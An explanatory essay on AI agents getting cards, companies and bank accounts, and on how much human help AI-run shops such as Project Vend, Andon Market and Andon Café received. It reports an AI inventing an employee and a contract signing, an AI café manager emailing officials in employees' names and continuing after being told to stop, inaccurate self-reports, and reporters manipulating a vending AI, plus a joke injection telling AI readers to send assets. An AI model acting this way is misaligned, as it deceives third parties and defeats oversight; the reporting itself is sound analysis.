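The process starts with a customer who already has a card, so her bank has already identified her. The agent's developer registers the agent with Mastercard. The customer then authorizes the agent to use her card within limits she sets, and Mastercard creates a token for that agent. When the agent buys something, it presents the token instead of the card number. The merchant and the bank can tell that an agent is paying and whose card it is using. The bank approves or declines the payment and charges the customer's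 account as usual. Visa has a similar scheme.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol adds a record of what the customer wanted. She signs a digital mandate, such as one to buy up to 200 cans of cola at no more than 60 cents each, and the agent can then buy while she is asleep. If the agent orders 2,000, anyone can check the order against the mandate. Payment firms such as Stripe offer businesses a simpler option, a virtual card with a spending limit. A company can create one for an agent once Stripe has verified the company.

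These schemes let a bank confirm that an agent has permission to act, which was one of the two questions American Banker's panel of experts raised. They do less to settle the other question, which was who absorbs the loss when an agent with permission makes a bad purchase. All of them still depend on the original identity check, because the agent's own credential is tied to a customer whom a bank or payment firm has verified. A crypto wallet doesn't require such a customer, but most landlords and wholesalers want to be paid in ordinary money.

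### What the account holder can do during a test

In a test that uses the ordinary financial system, someone other than the AI can see every payment, can stop most of them, and must bear the cost of each one. These three conditions all affect the result.

An account holder who sees a payment coming can choose whether to stop it. If Maria is alerted that the AI is about to spend $60,000 on lamps and does nothing, she has in a sense let it through. Readers of the results can't tell whether she silently approved the payment or didn't notice it unless she records which alerts she got and whether she looked at them. She could have the alerts sent to a colleague who has no power over the account, but the bank will still call Maria if it suspects fraud.

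She can also block payments in advance. A virtual card with a $500 limit, for example, prevents the $60,000 mistake. This is a sensible precaution, and most organisers with their own money at stake would take it. But the AI being tested then can't lose more than $500 at a time, so a good result might be partly due to the limit.

Being liable gives her a reason to use both powers. Maria's company has to pay any debts the AI runs up, and although the LLC shields her personal savings from most of them, she probably put up the starting capital herself. An organiser who could make the AI responsible for the debts might let it go bankrupt for the sake of the experiment.

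If the restrictions of 2026 lead the bank to insist that a person log in to send a transfer, Maria has to make every transfer herself, even if she only copies figures from the AI's instructions. Her AI might avoid this by choosing suppliers that take cards, but some of them will charge more than a factory that wants a bank transfer. If she shares her password instead, the bank may lock the account during the test, and the shop's sales will fall for a reason unrelated to the AI's skill. An organiser therefore needs to publish, along with the profit, who could log in, what limits applied, and which payments a person or the bank held up.

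## Has any AI got a company and a bank account by itself?

On 1 May 2026, a small crypto project called ClawBank announced that its AI agent, Manfred, had set up an American company by itself. Nijkerk (2026), in *The Protocol*, a newsletter from the crypto news site CoinDesk, reported that Manfred had obtained an employer identification number from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and had a crypto wallet and a bank account with federal deposit insurance. ClawBank's developer, Justice Conder, said that to the company's knowledge no AI had previously "autonomously initiated and completed the legal formation of its own corporation".

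This seems to contradict the rules on tax numbers and bank accounts, which both require a human. The most likely explanation is that Manfred filled in forms that had a person's details on them, though press reports of the announcement don't identify that person.

### Manfred's paperwork

ClawBank's post on X cited the registration of Aineko LLC in Ohio, according to JBizNews, so Conder's "corporation" is a limited liability company. Whoever forms an LLC in Ohio signs short articles of organization and names a statutory agent, an Ohio resident or a company that accepts legal papers for the business. The form doesn't require the owners' names. Software could fill in the whole form, but someone with an Ohio address has to agree to be the statutory agent. Ohio publishes these filings, so the agent's name should be on the public record, though neither Nijkerk nor JBizNews gives it.

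*Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post from the blockchain services company BlockEden.xyz, says that Manfred then completed Form SS-4 on the IRS website and had a tax number within seconds. That speed is normal because the online application is automatic, so no official considered whether an AI may found a company. But the application requires the name and taxpayer number of the human "responsible party", and Manfred has no such number.

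According to BlockEden.xyz, either ClawBank named Conder or another human as the responsible party, in which case Manfred isn't the controller on record, or the form contained statements that the IRS would regard as inaccurate. The first is much more likely, since the website needs a real person's number and ClawBank said that "ownership and tax rules" still applied where required. BlockEden.xyz's post opens by saying that no human signed the founding documents, which is hard to reconcile with its own legal analysis.

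The bank account raises the same problem, because a bank has to identify the people behind a company. Deposit insurance doesn't show who they were, because it only protects money held at an insured bank. FX Empire's *ClawBank ($CLAWBANK) Profile & Statistics* describes ClawBank, which isn't itself a bank, as a layer of software that relies on outside providers to create accounts and handle compliance. The customer in the bank's files could therefore be Aineko LLC, Conder's firm Fraction Software, or Conder himself.

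The order of events is also unclear. A company normally forms before it applies for a tax number, according to guidance for foreign businesses from the International Trade Administration (2025), a US government agency, and the bank wants both the registration and the tax number. *ClawBank and Shodai Ship the First Ricardian Contract Signed Between Agents*, an article from June, says the account opened on the same day as the company. But JBizNews reports that a manifesto in Manfred's name mentioned a bank account before the Ohio registration. If the manifesto was accurate, that account can't have belonged to Aineko, which didn't exist yet.

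Several accounts do include a human in the process. The June article mentions a human "only at the original filing step". Claw Times (2026), an anonymous site, says the law allows an AI to incorporate a company if a human co-signs the first filing, and the blog Rentier Digital says that Conder "filled a form". None of these is strong evidence, and they may have borrowed from one another, but they fit the rules, unlike the version with no human.

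ClawBank could settle most of this by publishing the Ohio filing and naming the responsible party and the bank's customer. Seeing Manfred's instructions would also help. JBizNews relays ClawBank's claim that Manfred formed the company without any direct instruction, but ClawBank announced in the same post that agents on its system could now launch registered companies. Manfred presumably had a tool for forming companies, which makes it less surprising that it eventually formed one. A general instruction to become a business would also have been enough to prompt this.

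A deal in June gives some idea of how much Conder tells his agents. ClawBank and Shodai, which makes software for digital agreements, said that two incorporated ClawBank agents had negotiated and signed a contract for a logo. Unchained reported that Conder told the press it wasn't a scripted demonstration, and that he had given the agents one goal, to "find another legal entity, and buy or sell something". So a human decided that there would be a deal, and the agents worked out what to trade, the price and the deadline. That takes a respectable amount of business judgement for software. But if Conder owns both companies, he was both buyer and seller, and no money was really at risk.

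ClawBank also had reasons to make the story dramatic. The announcement advertised a product, and a crypto token with ClawBank's name was on sale. Nine days after the announcement, FX Empire recorded about $181,000 of trading in the token over one day. Some coverage was cautious, such as Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet*, which used words like "claimed" and "allegedly". But Claw Times said the LLC "belongs to the agent itself". That is wrong, however much of the paperwork Manfred did, because an AI can't own anything.

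### Meow and the selfie

Meow, an American financial technology company, offers a similar service and has published much more about the human's role. When the service for AI agents launched in April 2026, The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* described its scope as new, because Meow lets an agent set up an account and then run it, whereas card networks let an agent pay from an existing one. Meow isn't a bank. Its partner Grasshopper Bank provides the accounts, according to Meow's *How to Open a Business Bank Account with an AI Agent*.

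Meow's advertising claims more than its technical explanation does. Meow's *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* lists "complete KYC" among the things a customer can do through an AI model. But *Founder Identity Verification* (Crawford, 2026), a post on Meow's website, calls the identity check "the single human-touch moment in the agentic formation flow" and says that Meow keeps it away from the AI by design.

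Suppose Maria uses Meow for her AI-run shop. Her agent prepares the company's papers, applies for the tax number and fills in the bank application. When it reaches the question about the owner, it contacts Plaid, a company that verifies identities for financial firms. The agent sends an empty request because it doesn't have Maria's details. Plaid sends back a link and a reference code, and the agent passes the link to Maria.

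She opens it on her phone and photographs her passport or driving licence. Plaid checks that the document looks genuine and reads her details from it. She then takes a selfie, which Plaid compares with the photograph on the document, and enters her Social Security number and home address. Plaid passes the result to the bank's compliance system, which runs the bank's own checks. The agent learns only whether she passed, the reference code and the time.

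Crawford gives two reasons for this arrangement. The bank must verify its customer in a system that it controls or contracts for, and a conversation with a chatbot isn't one. A language model is also a poor place to keep a Social Security number, because the company that runs the model may log the conversation.

The selfie makes it hard for the agent to pass the check with a stolen photograph of someone's passport. If the photograph is blurry, Maria can try again, but repeated mismatches go to Plaid's compliance staff, so the agent can't keep retrying a failed check unnoticed. A match with a sanctions list stops the application at once, and Maria has to take it up with the bank.

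Maria's part is close to a formality. "Single" is a slight exaggeration, because Crawford's own agent asked four questions before it handed over to Plaid. In Meow's *Form Your LLC in Claude*, a founder's walkthrough, the AI model Claude also answered the bank's questions about the source of the money, using what the founder had told it. The facts people supplied were minor, but a test organiser should still record them.

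After the first company, the human may have less to do. Crawford says Meow reuses a customer's verification for later companies under the same profile, so the agent doesn't ask for the documents again. Maria's agent might then form a second LLC and apply for its account while she is asleep. The IRS would slow the agent a little, because it issues only one employer identification number per responsible party per day. Maria would still be the named person behind each company, and the bank or the IRS would contact her if the agent misused it.

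Once the account is open, the agent can do most of a finance clerk's work. *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts*, a page by the venture capital fund Archetype, gives examples such as wiring $12,000 to a supplier and creating a card with a $500 monthly limit. The customer sets the spending rules. Archetype also concedes that the Federal Reserve won't recognise agents as financial actors in their own right any time soon.

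For a real-money test, this is a practical way around the large banks' restrictions on outside agents. An organiser can verify her identity once, set the limits in advance and let the AI make the payments, but the AI still needs her to get the account.

### A wallet needs no passport

Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, said in March 2026 that AI agents can't open bank accounts, and offered crypto wallets as the alternative. He was still right about the law after Meow launched its service a month later, because the customer of a Meow account is a person or their company.

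A crypto wallet doesn't require a customer or an identity check. It depends on a private key, which is a very large random number. A program can pick one in a fraction of a second and calculate a public address from it, and anyone can then send money to that address. To spend the money, the program uses the key to produce a digital signature for each payment. The computers that maintain the blockchain, a shared public record of transactions, check that the signature matches the address, but they cannot check whether a human or a program made it.

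Coinbase sells tools for this, so Armstrong's remark was also good for business. In February 2026 the company released a product to "give any agent a wallet", as The Block, a crypto news site, put it in a headline. White, in *Coinbase must be concerned I'm at risk of running out of material*, responded with a joke message telling any AI reading it to forget its duties and send her all its assets. The joke points to a real risk, because if someone persuades an agent to make such a transfer, the payment is normally final and there's no bank to hold it and phone the owner.

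An AI faces an identity check again when it needs to turn crypto into dollars. It usually has to go through an exchange, which must verify its customers' identities, and then to a bank account. Coinbase's own trading agent can work through the user's main Coinbase account or in a separate sandbox, according to The Next Web's *Coinbase launches an AI agent that can trade crypto*. A user who connects a main account has already been through Coinbase's checks.

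Regulators want to close some of the remaining gaps. In a report summarised by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026), the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, says that crypto firms should collect sender and recipient details even when one side uses a self-held wallet. A fact sheet from the Senate Banking Committee describes a bill that would require American crypto brokers, dealers and exchanges to run customer identification programmes like those of banks. These measures make it harder to do much with the money anonymously, but they don't stop a program from creating a key.

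An AI could try to do business only in crypto, buying data and computing power from sellers that accept it and charging other programs for its work. This market is still small. The June article on ClawBank's contract reports that x402, a Coinbase system that lets software pay for things on the web, handled about 75 million transactions in 30 days. They were worth $24 million in total, an average of 32 cents each. Payments that small might suit an AI that sells weather data, but Suleyman's AI entrepreneur has to pay a factory. Nathan McCauley, who runs the crypto bank Anchorage Digital, expects agents to need bank accounts and access to cash and cards as well as crypto wallets, according to The Block's *Anchorage CEO says AI agents need bank accounts for 'The Jetsons'-like future* (2026).

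### Who else has the key?

A blockchain shows every payment from a wallet, but not who decided to make it. A private key is only a number, so the developer who set up the wallet can keep a copy and sign payments at any time, and the public record will look the same as if the AI had signed them. Some wallets require several keys to move money, such as two out of three. If the developer has two of them, she can spend the money alone, while the AI needs her signature to spend anything.

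Truth Terminal, a chatbot whose wallet passed $1 million, didn't get rich without human help. Its promotion of a joke cryptocurrency was odd and impressive marketing, and may well have made its creator's wallet much more valuable. But the creator, Andy Ayrey, held or shared control of the funds, so a human could decide whether and when to sell, and whether to guard the wallet against thieves. Much of the $1 million was also the market price of a volatile token, and anyone who wanted to spend it as dollars would have needed an account at an exchange.

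A developer can give up her copy of the key. For example, she can create the key inside a secure part of a computer chip that lets the program use it but prevents anyone, including her, from reading it. If she sets this up correctly, only the program can sign payments. She can still switch off the server, and if she kept the right to change the program's instructions, she can still tell it what to buy. The companies that issue the main dollar-linked tokens, called stablecoins, can also freeze the tokens at a given address.

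### Forms, money and ownership

Announcements like ClawBank's conflate filling in the forms, controlling the money and being the legal owner. An AI can fill in the forms without controlling the money, and it can control the money without being the legal owner.

| Case | Filled in the forms | Controls the money | Legal owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manfred | Probably most of them | Can move some funds, but ClawBank hasn't said who else can | A person or company that the press reports don't name |
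| An agent using Meow | Nearly all, apart from the identity check | Within limits that the customer sets | The customer or her company |
| An AI with a self-held wallet | None needed | Fully, only if nobody else has the key or can redirect the AI | Usually whoever runs the AI |
| Truth Terminal | None needed for the wallet | Ayrey held or shared control | Not the AI |

Filling in forms tests an agent's ability, but it is no longer a very demanding test. Current models can follow the instructions on a tax form, and companies such as Meow sell the whole process as a service. If Manfred did everything ClawBank described, it showed that an agent can work through several official websites in the right order, which many founders would pay for.

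Control of the money matters more for judging an AI's performance, and it comes in degrees. An AI that can spend the whole balance, with nobody able to stop it, has much more control than one that can spend $500 a month on a card, but few organisers would want to risk their own savings that way.

Ownership of a company doesn't depend on an AI's abilities. ClawBank hasn't said that Aineko is a company without an owner. If it has a single human owner, the IRS by default ignores the company for income tax and treats its profits as the owner's. The owner would then have to report any profit from Manfred's trading on a personal tax return.

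## What did people do in the shops run by AI?

ClawBank hasn't named the people behind Manfred's company, but Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests how AI systems behave, has been far more open about its part in AI-run shops. Since 2025 it has put AI agents in charge of vending machines, a boutique and a café. Its partners and visiting reporters have described in some detail what people did there.

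### A fridge in Anthropic's office

The first shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. It stood in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In spring 2025 a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran it for about a month. Andon Labs had already tested models on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, and the fridge was a physical version of it.

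*Project Vend*, Anthropic's report on this first phase, reproduces some of Claudius's instructions, which stated that it owned the machine, had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on the messaging platform Slack. Nearly all the customers worked for Anthropic.

Andon Labs staff came to the office periodically to fill the fridge. They also played the part of the wholesaler without making this clear to Claudius, whose email tool couldn't send real emails. When Claudius found a seller of Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, somebody at Andon Labs presumably placed the order and paid. Claudius therefore never had to deal with the problems a real wholesaler might have raised, such as refusing to deal with software or asking for a signature or a minimum order.

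Claudius's instructions required it to pay Andon Labs an hourly fee for physical work, though Anthropic's report doesn't give the amount. This rule is sensible, because a shop with free labour looks more profitable than it is. But the instructions also included the line "you can ask questions for free", so Claudius could get unlimited advice without paying, even though most businesses pay more for an hour of a consultant's time than for an hour of shelf-stacking.

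Customers also gave Claudius advice. One suggested taking pre-orders for unusual items, and Claudius promptly announced a "Custom Concierge" service. Another asked why it gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius announced that it would drop the discounts, but was offering them again within days.

The overseers seem to have let Claudius make its own mistakes. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind, and nobody made it take the money. The shop ran at a loss, and its value fell most sharply after Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it paid.

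Customers paid through Venmo, a payment app. For a while Claudius told them to send the money to an account it had made up. Anthropic doesn't say who held the real account.

Claudius also made up a contract signing. On 31 March 2025 it referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. That night it claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the cartoon *The Simpsons*, to sign its original contract with Andon Labs. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, in a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it couldn't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

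Any agreement about the fridge was between people at the two companies. To find out who signed a document in one of these tests, it is better to check the document than to ask the AI.

### A human check on every purchase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the December report on the second phase, describes a larger business run by newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. San Francisco got a second machine, and the offices in New York and London got one each. Claudius could now compare suppliers in a web browser and always see what it had paid for an item.

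Anthropic still didn't let Claudius pay for anything, "to ensure it always checked with a human before making purchases". The designers chose this as a precaution, not because the law required it, and it let a person block any order the business made. Anthropic doesn't report how often that person refused or changed an order, so it is unclear whether they simply paid for whatever Claudius chose, which would make the check close to a formality, or questioned prices, such as that of the cubes, as a purchasing manager would.

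Claudius also got an AI boss, Seymour Cash, which had to approve its financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic thinks the business may have started to make money despite its AI boss, which had the same underlying model as Claudius and many of the same blind spots. On this evidence, a second copy of the model is a poor replacement for a human approver.

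The business did much better than in the first phase, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedures. Claudius now had to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them, which made its quotes higher but more realistic. People wrote those procedures and kept rewriting the AI's instructions during the trial. The customers, who were Anthropic's staff, had also grown tired of haggling for discounts.

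Some of the profit also depended on equipment and labour for which Anthropic gives no costs. Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine to engrave tungsten cubes itself, which made it markedly easier to sell some kinds of cube at a profit. Anthropic doesn't say whether the shop paid for the machine. In its acknowledgements, Anthropic thanks two people for keeping the machines in their own offices running and stocked, and another two for "some sales advice", again without saying whether the shop paid. If it didn't, the profits make the shop look somewhat more successful than it was.

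People also stepped in when the AIs were about to make illegal deals. An engineer offered to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. Another employee then told the AIs that the Onion Futures Act, an American law of 1958, bans such contracts. Cash cancelled the deal and apologised "for the initial overreach". When somebody reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, until a colleague explained that the offer was below California's minimum wage and that Claudius had no authority to employ anyone.

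In another incident, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg" as a name for the AI chief executive. Claudius accepted an unsupported claim that a whole department had voted for the name, confused choosing a name with choosing who held the job, and announced that Mihir was now chief executive. The project's overseers had to restore Cash to the post.

Many of these rescuers were customers with no official role in the trial, so a log kept by Andon Labs could easily have missed them. Anthropic concluded that the AIs "still needed a great deal of human support", including both shelf-stacking and the rescues.

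### The Wall Street Journal's machine

Attempts to trick Claudius in Anthropic's offices eventually slowed, so Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try. They tested the setups from both phases in their newsroom. The AI again had to order stock, set prices and make a profit, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). The reporters talked it into what Il Sole 24 Ore describes as a sort of socialist revolution, in which it gave away snacks and a PlayStation 5. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) says they got its entire inventory for free and the machine went bankrupt.

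The reporters intervened by working against the AI. The bankruptcy is good evidence that a determined group could manipulate the AI, but weaker evidence about ordinary customers, who have less time to spend on a vending machine.

It also gives a rough idea of how much colleagues in Anthropic's office helped. Someone there spoke up about the onions, while the journalists competed to get free things.

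Anthropic doesn't say who stocked the snack machine in the newsroom or who had to approve its orders. If Anthropic's rule about purchases also applied there, a person approved the purchase of a PlayStation.

### Andon Market

Andon Labs' next shop, Andon Market, had a much larger budget. The boutique opened in the Cow Hollow neighbourhood of San Francisco on 10 April 2026. According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report, founders Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and put $100,000 in a bank account. They gave a debit card to an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and told it to turn a profit.

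Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna then designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and picked the staff. It supervises the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. Customers pick up a telephone receiver, tell Luna what they have chosen, and hear the price.

The three-year lease on Union Street commits Andon Labs to $270,000 in rent, far more than Luna's $100,000 budget. That budget would cover about 13 months of rent. Claudius was told in its instructions that it would go bankrupt if its balance reached zero, but Andon Labs will still owe the rent if Luna runs out of money.

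Luna told Sherwood News in *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market* that "I own and operate Andon Market", then later in the same conversation correctly said that the shop is "fully owned by Andon Labs Inc." But Andon Market's website calls the shop San Francisco's "first AI-owned boutique" and gives Luna's title as "Owner". Luna also listed the services it uses, including Stripe for payments, Square for the checkout and Gusto for personnel. Andon Labs presumably opened those accounts.

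People do all the physical work. Andon Labs' own team did it at first, according to Good Morning America. Luna then advertised for staff on the jobs site Indeed and interviewed the candidates. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes how one of its hires, Felix Johnson, greets customers and restocks shelves. Staff also take in deliveries, open the doors and watch for shoplifters. In April, Johnson earned $24 an hour and two other workers earned $22.

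Andon Labs employs the workers. An article in Fortune (2026) reports that the company guarantees their pay and gives them full legal protection. The company has said that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", adding "For now." If the workers formed a union, they would bargain with Andon Labs, which could choose whether to consult Luna, although Luna told Sherwood News that they would bargain with Luna as the owner.

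Guaranteed pay makes the test easier in one respect. When a new shop is losing money, its staff worry about their wages and look for other jobs, and the owner has to persuade them to stay. Luna's staff can rely on a company with other sources of money to pay them.

Luna would have to sell about $37,000 of goods a month, the equivalent of 1,300 of its $28 mugs, just to cover the rent and one worker's wages. This rough estimate assumes that the worker earns $22 an hour for the 56 opening hours a week listed on the website. Those wages would be about $5,300 a month, bringing the total with rent to nearly $13,000. The estimate also assumes an average margin of about 35%, in line with what Luna said it aims for. The shop lost $13,000 in roughly its first two weeks.

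### How much autonomy is "full autonomy"?

Petersson told USA Today that apart from signing the lease, "she has full autonomy". Moneywise's *'It feels dystopian'* repeats this and then reports that Andon Labs' operations team still approves significant purchases. The two statements can't both be literally true. Petersson also told Fortune that Andon Labs' businesses have zero human "decision-makers", but someone who can refuse a large order makes a decision whenever one comes in.

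The founders may mean that nobody tells Luna what to propose. Blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes a company post saying that Andon Labs handed the shop over to Luna to "do whatever it wanted with it", and the odd stock suggests that Luna did have that freedom. Humans would still be able to veto the decisions with the most money at stake. Readers can't judge how much this restricts Luna, because these accounts don't give the price at which a purchase becomes significant.

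Luna described still more supervision to Sherwood News. It said that Leah Stamm of Andon Labs handles finances and some approvals, and that a "board" at the company signs off on changes in opening hours, large investments and shifts in policy. By Luna's account, Stamm also gives advice, and told it early on to "do the analysis, make the call, don't defer everything". When Luna kept reordering bottled water out of habit, she asked it to consider whether the shop needed any, and Luna cancelled the order and offered free tap water.

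Luna's statements aren't always reliable, however. According to Moneywise, Luna explained in an NBC interview why the shop stocked a particular brand of tea, then emailed to say, "We do not sell tea. I don't know why I said that." Luna later told Sherwood News that tea was one of the shop's better products. Perhaps the shop had started to sell tea by then. Luna's account of the approvals is more credible because it agrees with Moneywise's reporting, but Luna is the only source for the story about the water.

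*On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's site written in Luna's name, answers a reader of the forum Hacker News who had asked for logs separating human decisions from the AI's. According to the post, Luna had that week ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards, arranged to sell local artists' work on commission and changed the staff schedule, and "No human approved those decisions first". When a checkout tool broke, Luna asked the board for help. These examples are consistent with Luna making small decisions alone, but they are few, and the AI chose them, so they can't substitute for the logs the reader requested.

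Andon Labs could probably produce a list of the purchases that its AI agent Luna proposed and the ones the team turned down. The founders told Observer (*Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026) that they were "monitoring every interaction" and analysing the records. Outsiders could use such a list to check the claim of full autonomy in an afternoon.

There is decent evidence that Andon Labs doesn't prevent all of Luna's mistakes. Luna failed to schedule any staff for the shop's second day, and later in April its rota errors closed the shop for three days. It also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. If Andon Labs were intervening to make the AI look good, it would have caught at least the rota errors.

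### The first dismissal

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired someone. The details Stan took from the company and a Business Insider interview make this look more like a joint decision.

One worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, so the shop sometimes stayed closed for hours. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no further action. Eventually Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out.

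Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, thought the people behind the project had more or less led Luna to the decision. That seems fair, because Andon Labs chose the moment, the employee and the question, although it didn't tell Luna what to conclude. A manager whose superiors suddenly ask whether a particular employee is still a good fit can usually guess what they have in mind.

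In Barmann's account, Luna played a larger part in the final step, going through the proper process and informing the worker and the other staff. The two versions are compatible, since Luna could have written the messages while the company ended the contract, which only the company, as the employer, could do.

Petersson concluded that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. If so, the shop lost opening hours for months because Luna was slow to act, and the reminder from Andon Labs ended those losses. Any improvement in sales after August would be partly due to the reminder. Luna then recommended a replacement who may have been underqualified and had missed the first interview.

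By August the shop had made sales but no profit. A reporter from the news site SFGate visited in September, and Slashdot summed up the result in the headline "No Customers, Nothing Useful, And Losing Money Fast".

### Andon Café

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, a few days after the boutique. Its manager is Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini. The company again signed the lease itself and then gave the space to the AI, according to a post by lukaspetersson, *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*. People had also found the premises before Mona took over, so Mona had no say in the location, Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports. The café's website named a Swedish limited company, Vectorview AB, as the operator, according to The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot*.

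Mona found suppliers, created the menu and applied for permits. It also screened job applications, interviewed candidates by phone and hired the baristas. The baristas brew the coffee and serve the orders (Brooks, 2026, *The barista is human*).

Mona started with a little over $21,000. By early May the café had sold more than $5,700 of food and drink, but less than $5,000 of the budget remained, according to *Meet Mona* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Daily Sabah. Some of the money presumably went on equipment and other opening costs, so the drop of over $16,000 in a few weeks doesn't show that the café would keep losing money at that rate.

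Paperwork in Sweden is an extra problem for an AI because many services ask users to log in with BankID, an electronic identity that banks issue to human customers. Mona got a permit for outdoor seating partly because the police website for these permits didn't require BankID, according to Andon Labs' account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). A person would have had to log in to any service that did require it. The police sent Mona's first application back for revision. It included a sketch of the street, which Mona had never seen.

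When applying for an alcohol licence, Mona wrote to the licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee because it reasoned that officials would answer a human faster, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Somebody told it to stop, but it did it again in another employee's name.

Human proxies normally agree to lend their names and know how they will be used. These employees did neither. If one of the emails had contained a false statement about the café, the official would have had good reason to think that the employee named in it had made the statement. The failed instruction also shows that telling an AI to stop is a weak safeguard if it can still carry on. Andon Labs could have blocked outgoing mail under employees' names, or had a person read anything addressed to an authority.

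Willison argues that AI experiments should keep a human in the loop for outbound actions that affect other people, because the police and the suppliers never agreed to take part. Mona often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" when it needed to change or cancel a mistaken order. Willison's argument is strong as far as third parties' time is concerned. Human review would have a drawback for the experiment, though, because a person who reads every email before it goes out will correct some of them and so be partly responsible for the café's results.

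Outsiders already contribute more to these results than the organisers' records probably show. A supplier who agrees to cancel an order for the wrong goods saves the café money, and a police officer who returns a bad sketch gives Mona another chance to get its permit.

The baristas also dealt with Mona's ordering mistakes. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas couldn't stop such orders in advance, so they put the strangest purchases, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves, on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

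### The human part in each shop

The table sorts what people did in each shop into the five kinds of human help and marks the points that Anthropic, Andon Labs and the press coverage leave open.

| Experiment | Formality | Physical labour | Approval | Advice | Rescue from a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Somebody held the Venmo account; holder not disclosed | Andon Labs restocked for an hourly fee; amount not disclosed | Andon Labs supplied all the goods; refusals not disclosed | Free questions to Andon Labs; tips from customers | Staff corrected false claims but let the shop lose money |
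| Project Vend, second phase | A human paid for purchases; account holder not disclosed | Andon Labs and office staff restocked; charge not disclosed | A human checked every purchase; refusals not disclosed | Sales advice from two people; repeated changes to the AI's instructions | Staff stopped the onion contract and the illegal wage, and restored the AI boss |
| Wall Street Journal machine | Not disclosed by Anthropic | Not disclosed by Anthropic | Not disclosed by Anthropic | Reporters gave deliberately bad advice | Not disclosed by Anthropic |
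| Andon Market | Founders signed the lease; Andon Labs employs the staff | Andon Labs' team at first, then hired staff on guaranteed pay | Andon Labs approves significant purchases; threshold not disclosed | Andon Labs questioned the water order, by Luna's account | Andon Labs reminded Luna of its attendance policy |
| Andon Café | Andon Labs signed the lease; any BankID logins not disclosed | Baristas make and serve everything | Not disclosed | Baristas explained what the kitchen could cook | Police returned the sketch; staff told Mona to stop using their names |

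## What did people do in the online and trading experiments?

In the first well-known attempt to have an AI run an online business, a person carried out every step. An AI should still need less help running an online business than the AI shopkeepers Claudius and Luna did, because there are no shelves to stack or coffee to brew.

### HustleGPT

On 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, the designer Jackson Greathouse Fall told the model that it was "HustleGPT, an entrepreneurial AI". According to Fortune (2023), he gave it $100 and the sole goal of turning that into as much money as possible, and offered to be its liaison with the physical world. On Twitter, Fall (2023) promised to buy "anything it says to". The Hustle's *What happened with HustleGPT* reports that he ruled out manual labour and said he would post daily updates for 30 days.

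GPT-4 could write text but couldn't open a website or pay for anything. It suggested a site about eco-friendly products, and the site would earn a commission when readers bought something through its links. The first web address it proposed was over budget. Fall wrote that "we landed on" GreenGadgetGuru.com, which suggests that he had some part in the choice.

Someone who promises to do whatever a chatbot says still has many decisions to make. If GPT-4's instruction is to build a home page, Fall still has to choose a layout, crop the pictures and notice when a button doesn't work. According to *HustleGPT* (Concha, 2023), Fall owned a branding studio, so he did this sort of work for a living. Someone who had never made a website could have followed the same instruction just as faithfully and produced a much worse site.

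Fall also supplied the audience. He had fewer than 4,000 followers before the experiment and more than 96,000 a few days later, by Fortune's count. His first post reached 20 million views, according to Know Your Meme. A hundred dollars doesn't normally buy that much advertising, and most of these people came to watch the experiment rather than to buy green gadgets. Some offered to invest, and within days strangers had put in more than the original $100, which made the cash balance a poor measure of what GPT-4 could earn.

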